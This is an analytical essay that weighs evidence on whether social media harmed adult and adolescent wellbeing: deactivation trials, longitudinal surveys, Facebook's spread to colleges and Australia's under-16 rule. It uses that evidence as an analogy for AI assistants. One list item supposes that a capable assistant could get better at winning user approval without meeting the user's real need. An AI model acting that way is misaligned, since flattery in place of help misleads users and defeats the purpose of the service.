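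Companies can also have better signals and make little use of them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that platforms often survey users to gauge general sentiment but don't optimize feeds directly for the answers, relying instead on engagement because it is easier to collect. Most people who issue the warning also want better metrics, but they are less confident that companies can measure long-term benefit, or will act on the measurements when doing so means losing users.

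### The points in dispute

Sceptics can doubt that social media did much harm or deny that the harm would carry over to AI assistants, but the two arguments are hard to combine. Hinduja's argument depends on social media having hurt people through other people. If Odgers and Ferguson are right, there was little harm in the first place. A sceptic can still argue that either the harm was small or it came from something assistants lack. But strong evidence that social comparison made people miserable would support Hinduja's argument and weaken Odgers and Ferguson's.

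These two arguments also have different implications for AI. If platforms optimized for engagement for over a decade and users were mostly fine, that is mildly reassuring about imperfect proxies in general. If the harm came from features peculiar to social media, there is no such reassurance, and assistants could still have problems of their own.

The sceptics and the people issuing the warning disagree on eight questions:

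1. Did quitting social media make adults happier? Cowen treats the small average gains as the price of a useful service, while critics suspect that averages hide people who gained much more.
2. Did social media harm adolescents? Haidt and Zach Rausch, in the World Happiness Report (2026), separate whether the products are safe for a teenager now from whether they caused the historical decline in young people's mental health, which is harder to establish.
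3. Was the ranking algorithm to blame? The harm could have come from other users, or simply from the hours spent, in which case optimization matters less than the warning assumes.
4. Does choosing a product show that it is good for you? The economists' argument from large payments depends on this, and habit or a fear of being left out could undermine it.
5. Do users approve of AI answers that serve them badly? If they can usually judge the result, approval is a much better proxy than engagement was.
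6. Does using AI assistants leave people worse off? Trials can test this directly, without any analogy to social media.
7. Does a more capable assistant make the problem better or worse? It might understand what a user really needs, or it might get better at winning approval without meeting the need.
8. Do AI companies face the same incentives, and do the remedies carry over? Turley and Levitz think paying customers change the incentives, while the former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig expects the company to repeat Facebook's mistakes.

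## Did quitting social media make adults happier?

Heavy social media users tend to be less happy than light users, but that may be because unhappy people spend more time online. To find out what social media itself does, researchers run deactivation experiments, in which they pay randomly chosen users to quit. In the largest of these experiments, adults who quit Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better on average.

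### Four weeks off Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) paid 580 people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks, ending just after the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited through Facebook ads that mentioned only a study of internet browsing, and kept the 1,661 people who said they would stay off Facebook for four weeks for less than $102. They chose the 580 at random from this group and paid them $102 each. The other 1,081 used Facebook as usual, apart from a 24-hour break. The researchers checked profile pages several times a day and found that the paid group stayed off about 90% of the time.

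Quitting freed about an hour a day. People reported that they also used other social media less. They watched more television alone, spent more time on other solitary activities offline, and saw somewhat more of their friends and family. But when the researchers gave everyone a minute to list the friends they had met in person that week, people who had quit listed about as many as people who hadn't.

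After four weeks, the people who had quit scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of wellbeing. Life satisfaction rose most, by 0.12 SD, or about half a point on a scale where the other group averaged 12.3 out of 21. Anxiety and depression each fell by about 0.1 SD. The researchers also texted everyone daily to ask how they felt at that moment. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.01 to 0.06 SD, too little to distinguish from chance. The text messages could easily have missed a small effect, but their result was the weakest, which is a slight concern because they were the measure least open to hindsight.

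In the trial, quitting Facebook had about the same effect on people who mostly interacted with others as on people who mostly scrolled, although Mark Zuckerberg had suggested that passive scrolling was the less healthy way to use it.

The trial also showed that simply comparing heavier and lighter users can be misleading. When Allcott and colleagues compared them before the trial began, the gap in wellbeing for the same difference in daily use was about 0.23 SD, roughly two and a half times the effect of quitting.

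### Five weeks before the 2020 election

Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then joined a much larger project with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes trials with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the trials measure the effect of five further weeks away. Afterwards everyone reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time".

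Quitting Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.09), and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is less certain. If quitting had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time, but the team tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and after correcting for that, the result missed the threshold they had set in advance. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, equate the effects to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

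Meta paid for the project, which is a reason for suspicion. But the outside academics took no money from the company, as the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, explained in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. They also had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

People seem to have used their freed time differently from the participants in 2018, though the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. Between a quarter and a third of participants let software track their phones. Among them, those who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall, and those who quit Instagram didn't detectably reduce their phone use. The 2018 figures were participants' own estimates, so the tracked figures are probably more reliable.

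Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* quotes David Lazer, one of the researchers, as calling it "remarkable" that people felt better even though they had moved to other apps. This suggests that the benefit didn't come mainly from less screen time. Facebook and Instagram were apparently a little worse for people's mood than whatever replaced them. The replacements included TikTok and YouTube, which also optimize for engagement, so the trials don't compare using engagement-optimized products with going without them.

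On Facebook, people over 35 gained more from quitting than younger people did. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD, and no other group's gain was distinguishable from zero. This fits a common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the four groups of Instagram users narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the 2018 trial, people who were less happy at the start had gained more from quitting, but in 2020 they gained no more than anyone else.

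### Smaller trials and pooled averages

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials that had kept people off social media for at least a week, including their own from 2018. The average effect across those trials was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the new estimate for Facebook. The largest and smallest effects both came from one-week trials. Lambert and colleagues found a very large gain from giving up social media. Mosquera and colleagues found that people who gave up Facebook reported less depression and healthier activities, but their overall emotional state hardly improved.

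| Trial | Given up | Length | People compared | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Social media | 1 week | 140 | 0.47 SD |
| 2018 midterm trial | Facebook | 4 weeks | 1,661 | 0.09 SD |
| 2020 election, Facebook | Facebook | 5 weeks | 17,802 | 0.060 SD |
| 2020 election, Instagram | Instagram | 5 weeks | 13,480 | 0.041 SD |
| Mosquera and colleagues | Facebook | 1 week | 151 | 0.02 SD |

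Results from small trials vary a lot by chance. With 140 people in two equal groups, a gain must be at least about a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the gains reported in published small trials will tend to be too large.

Christopher Ferguson's review found an average effect no different from zero, which seems to contradict the figure of 0.11 SD. The average depends heavily on which trials a reviewer counts. Allcott and colleagues required at least a week of complete abstention, and they list 26 related randomized experiments that did not meet their criteria. A reviewer who includes shorter breaks, or trials in which people only cut down, is averaging the effects of different treatments.

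Cutting down often does little. Researchers asked young adults who used social media for nearly three hours a day to cut back for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes. None of the limits they tried meaningfully improved well-being, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. The main difficulty was that participants didn't keep to the limits. This could be evidence that social media is harmless or that people find it hard to use less. In another experiment, people who restricted their social media use became more mindful but also reported more negative emotion.

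A reviewer's conclusion also depends on which outcome they choose. In the 2018 trial, the rise in life satisfaction was statistically significant, but the text-message results showed no clear change. In the 2020 Facebook trial, happiness improved by 0.064 SD, while anxiety improved by only 0.028 SD, a difference small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Reviewers also have to decide how much each trial counts. The standard method weights a trial by the inverse of its variance, so precise trials count for more:

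average effect = Σ (dᵢ / vᵢ) / Σ (1 / vᵢ)

where dᵢ is the effect in trial i and vᵢ is the square of its standard error. The confidence interval for the 2020 Facebook estimate is 4.6 times narrower than the average interval in the seven earlier trials. It would therefore count about 21 times as much as a typical one of them, since 4.6² is about 21, and it would pull the average down from 0.11 SD. A review that omits it will probably put the effect too high or be too imprecise to detect it. "No different from zero" can also mean that the average was positive but the trials were too noisy to rule zero out.

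Some of the more striking headlines come from studies that belong in neither average. Medical News Today reported on one in which anxiety, depression and insomnia fell significantly among young adults who cut back on social media for a week. The study had no randomized control group, so nobody can tell how many would have improved anyway.

In another trial, researchers used an app to block all internet access on participants' phones, not only social media, for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on other computers. Their mental health, wellbeing and sustained attention improved, partly because they spent more time socializing in person, exercising and being in nature. This suggests that taking away the substitutes for social media matters, though the app also blocked maps, email and everything else people do online with their phones.

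The average improvements are better evidence than the finding that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. If each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, and the three were unrelated, 87.5% of people would improve on at least one.

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen on a deactivation study code-named Project Mercury. The study became public in November 2025, when lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms quoted internal documents in a court filing. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted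 by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, replied that the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes". In posts covered by Fast Company, Stone said the disappointment was that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs about a product influence how they feel when they stop using it.

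Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies almost as much to the published trials, including the one Meta paid for. The coverage gave no sample size or effect size, and the underlying documents weren't public, so Project Mercury is consistent with the published trials but adds little to them. It is more relevant to whether companies noticed harm and were slow to act. If the allegations are accurate, some employees saw a warning and Meta kept it private. Yet in the same year Meta funded a much larger trial whose results it couldn't suppress, which would be strange if it was determined to hide the answer.

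### What could bias the results

People in these trials know whether they have quit. Someone who has heard that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and then report that they do. Two-thirds of participants in the 2018 trial agreed beforehand that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realize they didn't miss it.

The researchers took some precautions against participants trying to please them. In 2018 they asked participants what they thought the study was trying to show. About 62% thought the researchers had no particular agenda or weren't sure, and the effects were similar among those who thought the aim was to make Facebook look bad. In 2020 everyone quit for at least a week, so both groups felt they were taking part in a study of quitting. These precautions don't address people who sincerely expected to feel better. Their expectations would push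 the estimate up, and an effect of 0.06 SD is small enough that a little optimism could account for much of it.

The payments could also inflate the measured effect of quitting on happiness. People who quit received $102 more than the others in 2018 and $125 more in 2020, and extra money may lift someone's mood slightly.

The benefit of quitting may also have been larger than it would be in an ordinary month because of the elections. In 2020, people who stayed on the platforms felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, and quitting prevented more than half of that drop. But people who were more politically engaged didn't gain significantly more from quitting, and only about 6% of the content people saw on Facebook that year was about politics.

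Other features of the trials probably make social media look less harmful than it is. Most participants in 2020 replaced one app with others, so the estimates leave out any harm that the apps have in common. The control groups had also quit briefly. Participants who had stayed off for four weeks in 2018 still reported using Facebook less a month later, so a week away may also have had a lasting benefit for the 2020 control group and narrowed the difference between the groups, though probably not by much.

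A bigger problem is that participants' friends stayed online. Someone who quits alone misses the invitations and news that everyone else still shares there. If their friends quit too, the group might find other ways to keep in touch. The closest evidence comes from 2004 and 2005, when Facebook spread from one US college to another and students on each campus got access at about the same time. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, whose study Allcott and colleagues use for comparison, estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is larger than the trial estimate of 0.060 SD, but not by enough to suggest that the trials miss an enormous effect. Facebook was also a very different product then, with no news feed.

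It's harder to tell which way the selection of participants biased the result. Fewer than 1% of the people invited in 2020 completed the trial, and it left out anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to quit. Some of those people may rely on Facebook for company and would have been miserable without it, while others may be hooked and might have gained the most from quitting. In 2018, the effect on wellbeing didn't clearly differ between participants who had asked for more money to quit and those who had asked for less, which is weak evidence that the cutoff didn't change the result much.

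The effects of quitting for longer are also unclear. The novelty might wear off, or people might rebuild habits and friendships that take more than five weeks to restore. The text messages from 2018 showed no trend from week to week, but they were too imprecise to rule one out.

Together, the trials make it unlikely that quitting only one platform for a few weeks has a large benefit on average. The evidence best fits a small benefit, though participants' expectations of feeling better could explain some of it. This lends some support to the claim that social media left users worse off, but much less than critics of social media usually suggest.

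### How much is 0.06 SD?

Allcott and colleagues compare their estimates with 419 trials of psychological treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD. Quitting Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and quitting Instagram about 15%, which isn't trivial for something anyone can do for free. The paper swaps the two percentages in one passage, and Northeastern's article repeats the mistake.

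Other comparisons make the effect of quitting look smaller. In the 2020 sample, Republicans scored 0.48 SD higher than Democrats on the same emotional index, after accounting for other characteristics. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, psychological distress rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. The estimated effect of quitting Instagram on people that age was about 17% as large as that increase. The researchers warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17% of it, because one person quitting for five weeks is very different from a whole country joining over fifteen years.

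The gain looks larger when compared with income, partly because income and happiness are only weakly related. In 2018, the gain of 0.09 SD was as large as the difference in wellbeing associated with about $30,000 of extra income.

Allcott and Gentzkow acknowledge some disagreement among their co-authors about how far the results generalize, but think they add to a "collage of evidence" that social media has contributed to the broader decline in wellbeing. The trials included no one under 18, so they aren't direct evidence about teenagers.

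An average of 0.06 SD could also conceal people whom quitting makes unhappier. If 30% of users gained 0.4 SD, 20% lost 0.3 SD and the rest were unaffected, the average would be

0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD

Nobody can observe the same person both quitting and not quitting over the same weeks, so a trial can't show which individuals were better off for quitting and which were worse off. Researchers can only compare the groups they think to examine.

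The 2018 participants described very different experiences. About 80% of those who quit thought it had been good for them. One had started "reading books and playing the piano" again, which phone use had displaced. Another, an introvert who spent a lot of time alone, "felt very cut off from people that I like". People who quit also knew less about the news and held less polarized views on political issues, and a question about mood wouldn't measure either effect.

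### What would settle the question

Most of the large trials took place in the United States. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* sets out a plan to have people in 23 countries reduce their use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants, and to test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. But that is only about 350 people per country, so an effect would have to be around 0.3 SD to show up reliably in any one country.

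To find out what happens when friends quit together, researchers would have to randomize whole social groups, such as university halls or small towns. That takes many more people, because members of a group resemble one another and each one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in wellbeing that lies between groups. With groups of 200 and a ρ of just 0.01, the multiplier is about 3. A trial that needed 4,400 people on each side to detect an effect of 0.06 SD would now need about 13,000, or 66 groups.

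The people who quit should give up all social media for a year, so that they can't switch from Instagram to TikTok. To account for participants' expectations, the comparison group could give up something else that many people believe is bad for them, such as mobile games, and everyone could predict beforehand how they would feel. Researchers should look at sleep and medical records as well as survey answers, and decide before they begin which vulnerable groups to examine. If quitting still improved wellbeing by only 0.06 SD, and did no more for people who were already struggling, it would be hard to argue that social media was making adults much unhappier.

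## Did social media harm adolescents?

The large deactivation trials left out everyone under 18, the group people worry about most. For teenagers, researchers have mostly had to rely on surveys and natural experiments, and they disagree about what these show. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, with Haidt's co-author Zach Rausch, think social media has made many adolescents anxious and depressed. Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the evidence for this is weak.

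The two camps disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book, Odgers (2024) worried that blaming social media might distract people from the real causes of young people's distress. But in a passage highlighted by the blog Elezea, she also called for considerable reforms to the platforms.

The camps also disagree about how much proof is enough. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) say they are making the case for the prosecution, and ask readers to judge it by the standard of a civil trial, which is whether a claim is more likely true than not. They argue that mistakenly rejecting their case would mean millions of children suffered, whereas mistakenly accepting it would mean children waited until 16 to open an account. Odgers's worry about distraction is a reason to doubt that a false alarm would do so little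 harm.

### The decline since 2012

Haidt, in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, dates the start of the decline to around 2012, as smartphones were spreading, and stresses that it began at the same time in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A shared starting date counts against explanations specific to one country. Haidt and Rausch also cite results from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018.

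Over a longer period, the decline looks much less universal. Under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand now rate their lives almost a point lower in Gallup polls, on a scale from 0 to 10, than they did a decade ago, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford. The average for young people elsewhere rose. The World Happiness Report compares recent polls with those of 2006 to 2010 and finds that young people's wellbeing fell only in those four countries and Western Europe. In the other regions, which have about 90% of the world's population, young people rate their lives higher than before or have at least gained relative to older people. The polls and PISA cover different ages and years, so both could be right.

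Haidt's argument doesn't easily explain why youth wellbeing has dropped so much in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, because young people use social media in similar amounts and in similar ways everywhere. Latin Americans use it heavily and have high youth wellbeing. Heavy use is more common in the Middle East and North Africa than in other regions, and youth wellbeing there hasn't fallen. The World Happiness Report's chapter on international evidence finds a stronger link between social media use and low life satisfaction in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but says this doesn't account for the large drops there.

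Social media could still do more damage in some societies than in others, perhaps where teenagers have weaker ties to family and neighbours. The report's editors take a similar position, calling heavy use an important part of the explanation in some countries, but not all of it. The trends aren't enough to tell whether they are right, because anything else that changed in rich Western countries after 2012 would fit the dates equally well.

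### Averages and heavy users

The sceptics' best-known result is that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. It comes from Orben and Przybylski's 2019 paper *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, which used three surveys of British and American teenagers with more than 350,000 participants in all. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they combine and what they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the alternatives instead of picking one.

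Haidt and Rausch object that this average blends too many things. Other researchers reanalyzed the same surveys, looking only at girls, social media, and symptoms of anxiety and depression, and found much stronger associations. Jeff Hancock and colleagues found the same pattern in a review of 226 studies. Social media use correlated at 0.01 with a broad measure of wellbeing, but at 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

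Haidt and Rausch also prefer to compare heavy users with light ones. In a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Roughly a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys were heavy users.

A doubled risk sounds alarming and a correlation of 0.13 sounds trivial, but they can describe the same teenagers. Suppose a quarter of teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 12.5% are depressed, and the correlation between heavy use and depression is

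r = (0.25 × 0.75 × 0.10) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.13

Heavy use then accounts for only 1.7% of the variation, because most heavy users aren't depressed and many depressed teenagers aren't heavy users. Even a correlation of 0.06 would be consistent with a rise in depression from 10% to about 14.5%. So Orben and Przybylski's small percentage doesn't by itself show that the problem is small. But the doubled risk is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that social media caused any of the depression.

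The newest international figures support the focus on girls. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed PISA answers from more than 270,000 students in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives on average, and satisfaction fell as use rose. Boys followed this pattern only in Western Europe and English-speaking countries. Western European girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day scored almost a point out of 10 lower than the lightest users. The gap was essentially zero for boys outside Western Europe.

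The averages also hide differences at the extremes, which are clearest among boys. The heaviest users were more likely than light users to rate their lives between 0 and 4, but also more likely to give a perfect 10. Teenagers who used no social media were over-represented at both extremes too. Some teenagers may use social media heavily because they have busy social lives, and others because they have nothing else to do.

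PISA also asked students whether they felt they belonged at their school. The World Happiness Report compares girls in Britain and Ireland near the top and bottom of the range for school belonging and for social media use. The difference in life satisfaction between high and low belonging was four times the difference between light and heavy social media use, and six times across all 47 countries. This fits Odgers's view that other things in teenagers' lives matter more. However, unhappiness may make teenagers feel left out at school, and social media may itself affect whether they feel they belong.

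### Which comes first?

If heavy social media use causes depression, the heavy use should usually come first. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, sets out two rival predictions. Haidt expects social comparison, perfectionism and the spread of emotions between friends to make heavy users more depressed over time. Odgers expects only the reverse, that struggling teenagers will turn to social media more.

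To test this, researchers survey the same teenagers repeatedly. The better analyses compare each teenager with their own usual level, with a model roughly like this:

depressionᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = aᵢ + b · depressionᵢ,ₜ + c · useᵢ,ₜ

i is the teenager, t is the survey, and aᵢ is how depressed that teenager tends to be. c measures whether a teenager who uses social media more than usual in one survey is more depressed than usual in the next. A second equation swaps depression and use to test Odgers's prediction. Because of aᵢ, a teenager who is always lonely and always online doesn't count as evidence for either side.

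Haidt and Rausch rely most on the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American project that has followed children from the age of 9 or 10. In one analysis, increases in social media use predicted later increases in depression. In another, early symptoms of anxiety and depression did not predict later use, contrary to what Odgers expects. Odgers cited three studies as evidence that poor mental health increases social media use and not the other way around, but Haidt and Rausch say the studies don't support this.

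By contrast, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that heavier social media use or more gaming led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. They followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, aged 11 to 14 at the start, over three school years.

The studies may disagree because their participants differed in age or in how they reported their time. Surveys a year apart will also miss an effect that appears within days and fades. Comparing teenagers with their own usual level doesn't account for everything that changes in their lives. Someone who falls out with friends in September may be on the phone more by October and depressed by the following spring, and this would look like an effect of the phone in the model. Since studies this large disagree, an extra hour a day probably has either a small effect on most teenagers or very different effects on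 different ones.

Age could be one of the differences. In research Orben herself led, the link between social media use and lower life satisfaction was strongest at 11 to 13 for girls and at 14 or 15 for boys. Haidt and Rausch cite this as a reason to set the minimum age at 16. Recent Australian research also suggests that starting later may protect mental health, and that parents and schools may matter as much as restrictions on platforms (Gilbert, 2026, *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*).

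### When Facebook reached the colleges

The best evidence about cause comes from how Facebook first spread. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in batches over the next two years. Students could join only once it had opened at their college. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the opening dates with a national survey that regularly asked college students about their mental health.

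They couldn't simply compare students before and after Facebook arrived, because students' mental health may have been getting worse anyway. Nor could they compare colleges with and without it, because the early colleges were more selective. They combined the two comparisons:

effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still waiting)

Suppose the share of students reporting depression rises from 10% to 13% at colleges where Facebook has just opened, and from 12% to 13% at colleges that don't have it yet. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, and a national event such as an election cancels out if it affects both equally. The method assumes that without Facebook, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups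 were changing by similar amounts before Facebook opened.

Braghieri and colleagues used this method to reach their estimate of 0.085 SD and also found signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. But the students were young adults using a website on a computer. American teenagers now average nearly five hours a day on social media, mostly on phones, and some start at 10 or 11. The study shows that a social network can harm the mental health of a community that adopts it, but it is much weaker evidence of how much today's products harm a 13-year-old.

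Researchers have studied the arrival of broadband in the same way. Haidt and Rausch describe studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health got worse after fast internet arrived, especially among young people and women. They found one study with the opposite result, in which American broadband expansion between 2000 and 2008 coincided with better wellbeing and fewer suicides. The researchers in that study attributed this mainly to a stronger local economy.

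Broadband brings games, films and pornography as well as social media, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media. Still, research in the World Happiness Report used differences in local internet speed in 30 European countries to study how internet use affected wellbeing. It found that internet use was bad for Generation Z, made almost no difference to people now in middle age, and was slightly good for baby boomers. Local economic change is unlikely to explain that pattern.

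### The average teenager and the worst cases

Experiments with young people mostly involve university students. In one that Haidt and Rausch consider especially important, researchers asked half of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Their depression and anxiety fell compared with the other half, who used it as usual, and they slept better. A review of 32 trials of cutting down on or quitting social media found average improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression and 0.22 in wellbeing.

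Haidt and Rausch use the second figure to estimate what would happen if young adults in general cut back. They take a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations would reduce that to about 5%, or roughly a third fewer cases. The arithmetic is right, and it shows how an average effect that sounds small can matter a great deal.

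But the estimate assumes that everyone gains equally, including people near the threshold, and that the gain lasts. It also depends heavily on which trials one believes. If everyone gained 0.06 SD, as did adults who quit Facebook before the 2020 election, the number of people below the threshold would fall by only about a tenth.

If sexual blackmail or relentless bullying lowered the wellbeing of 2% of teenagers by one standard deviation, the average for all teenagers would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which few surveys could detect. Haidt and Rausch call such experiences direct harms and say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents have them. In 2022 Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, which is threatening to release sexual images of someone. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received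 unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week.

Some of the totals Haidt and Rausch calculate from these figures are too rough to rely on. They apply the 13% to all 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who they assume use some platform, and get 5.7 million victims in any week. But 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million, and the survey covered only Instagram users aged 13 to 15. Even a tenth of their figure would be half a million children, so correcting the estimate doesn't remove the problem.

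This evidence supports restrictions on strangers contacting children, whatever social media does to average mood. It is less useful for explaining the decline since 2012, because the victims would have to be numerous enough, and harmed badly enough, to account for a rise in depression across whole countries. Survey answers suggest that teenagers have mixed experiences. In a 2024 Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 25% of American girls said social media hurt their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep, while 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

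### What experts agree on

In 2025 the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and colleagues tried to find out how much researchers agreed about smartphones, social media and adolescent mental health. More than 120 researchers rated 26 claims in several rounds. Over 90% accepted, at least roughly, that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use went along with attention problems and addictive behaviour. They also agreed that the evidence for age limits and school phone bans was still preliminary.

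This agreement is weak evidence that social media caused the decline. The claims that won near-unanimous support were carefully worded, and many were only that social media "may" be linked with a problem, so a person can accept all of them without believing that it was the cause. A panel will also look more united than the field is if sceptics are less likely to take part.

Official reviews have been more cautious. Britain's technology ministry commissioned a review from a group led by Orben. The resulting report, *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, stressed how little good causal evidence there was. It also warned that public debate confuses effects on individual children with effects on a whole population. A parent can be right that an app made their daughter ill even if banning it would barely change the national average.

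### Australia's age limit

Australia may eventually provide much better evidence. Since December 10, 2025, it has required platforms including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties under the rule.

The online-safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children and a parent of each shortly before the rule began, then surveyed about a quarter of these families again after three months. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) analyses the 803 children in the follow-up who were aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to eSafety's summary. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports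 that about 58% still used it at least daily, compared with roughly 60% before.

Most of these children didn't have to trick the platforms. Half of those who still had an account said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) covered a separate study of 408 adolescents, which also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account.

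The children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing hadn't changed. It would be a mistake to conclude that social media was doing them no harm, because so few had stopped using it. Suppose stopping improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, about what Haidt and Rausch would expect. The average over all the children would then rise by

0.044 × 0.2 ≈ 0.009 SD

The smallest change in average scores that eSafety reported as statistically significant, on any question, was 0.09 SD, ten times as large as a rise of 0.009 SD. Even if stopping had raised the wellbeing of each child who stopped by a full standard deviation, the average would have risen by only 0.044 SD, and the survey would probably not have detected it. To detect a rise of 0.009 SD reliably at its strict threshold, eSafety would need to follow about 90,000 children, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between a child's answers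 in the two surveys.

The two surveys are also hard to compare because they took place at different times of year. The first ran at the end of the Australian school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second ran in March and April. Children reported doing more homework in the second survey, but eSafety thinks the increase may have nothing to do with the rule. Some children had also moved to other products. The share using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, according to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*.

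The clearest changes were in what families believed and knew. The share of children who thought peers without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. One young teenager felt less left out because more friends were now off social media. But the share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which could make it harder for parents to help if something went wrong. When eSafety asked children how the rule had affected them, 65.4% said it had had no impact, 19.9% described negative effects and 11.5% described positive ones. Before the rule began, 43.8% had expected to be worse off.

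eSafety plans further surveys of these families for two years, and will combine them with phone-tracking data from volunteers and with health and education records. Its academic advisers include Orben, so sceptics will have had a say in the design.

### Trials in schools, and what would change minds

School phone bans offer a quicker test, but a weak one. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) found no difference in wellbeing between pupils at British schools that banned smartphones and pupils at schools that allowed them, as The Mental Elf's *Smartphone bans in schools are not associated with better mental wellbeing* explains. Pupils at schools with bans didn't spend less time on their phones outside school either. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (2026), a British working paper, points out that such bans leave total daily screen time almost unchanged, so they reveal little about the effects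 of reducing it.

Limits that apply at home address the question more directly. In pilots for the British government, Savanta tested three kinds of restriction on teenagers aged 13 to 17, including a limit of 15 minutes a day (*Social Media Intervention Research 2026*, 2026). Families reported better sleep, wellbeing and family life, according to the *Social media restriction pilots* report, but the researchers relied on interviews and didn't set out to establish cause.

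A trial in Bradford, in the north of England, should be more informative. Orben and the epidemiologist Dan Lewer designed it to randomly assign whole year groups to use an app that limits social media use and blocks it at night. Most of a pupil's school friends will therefore have the same limits.

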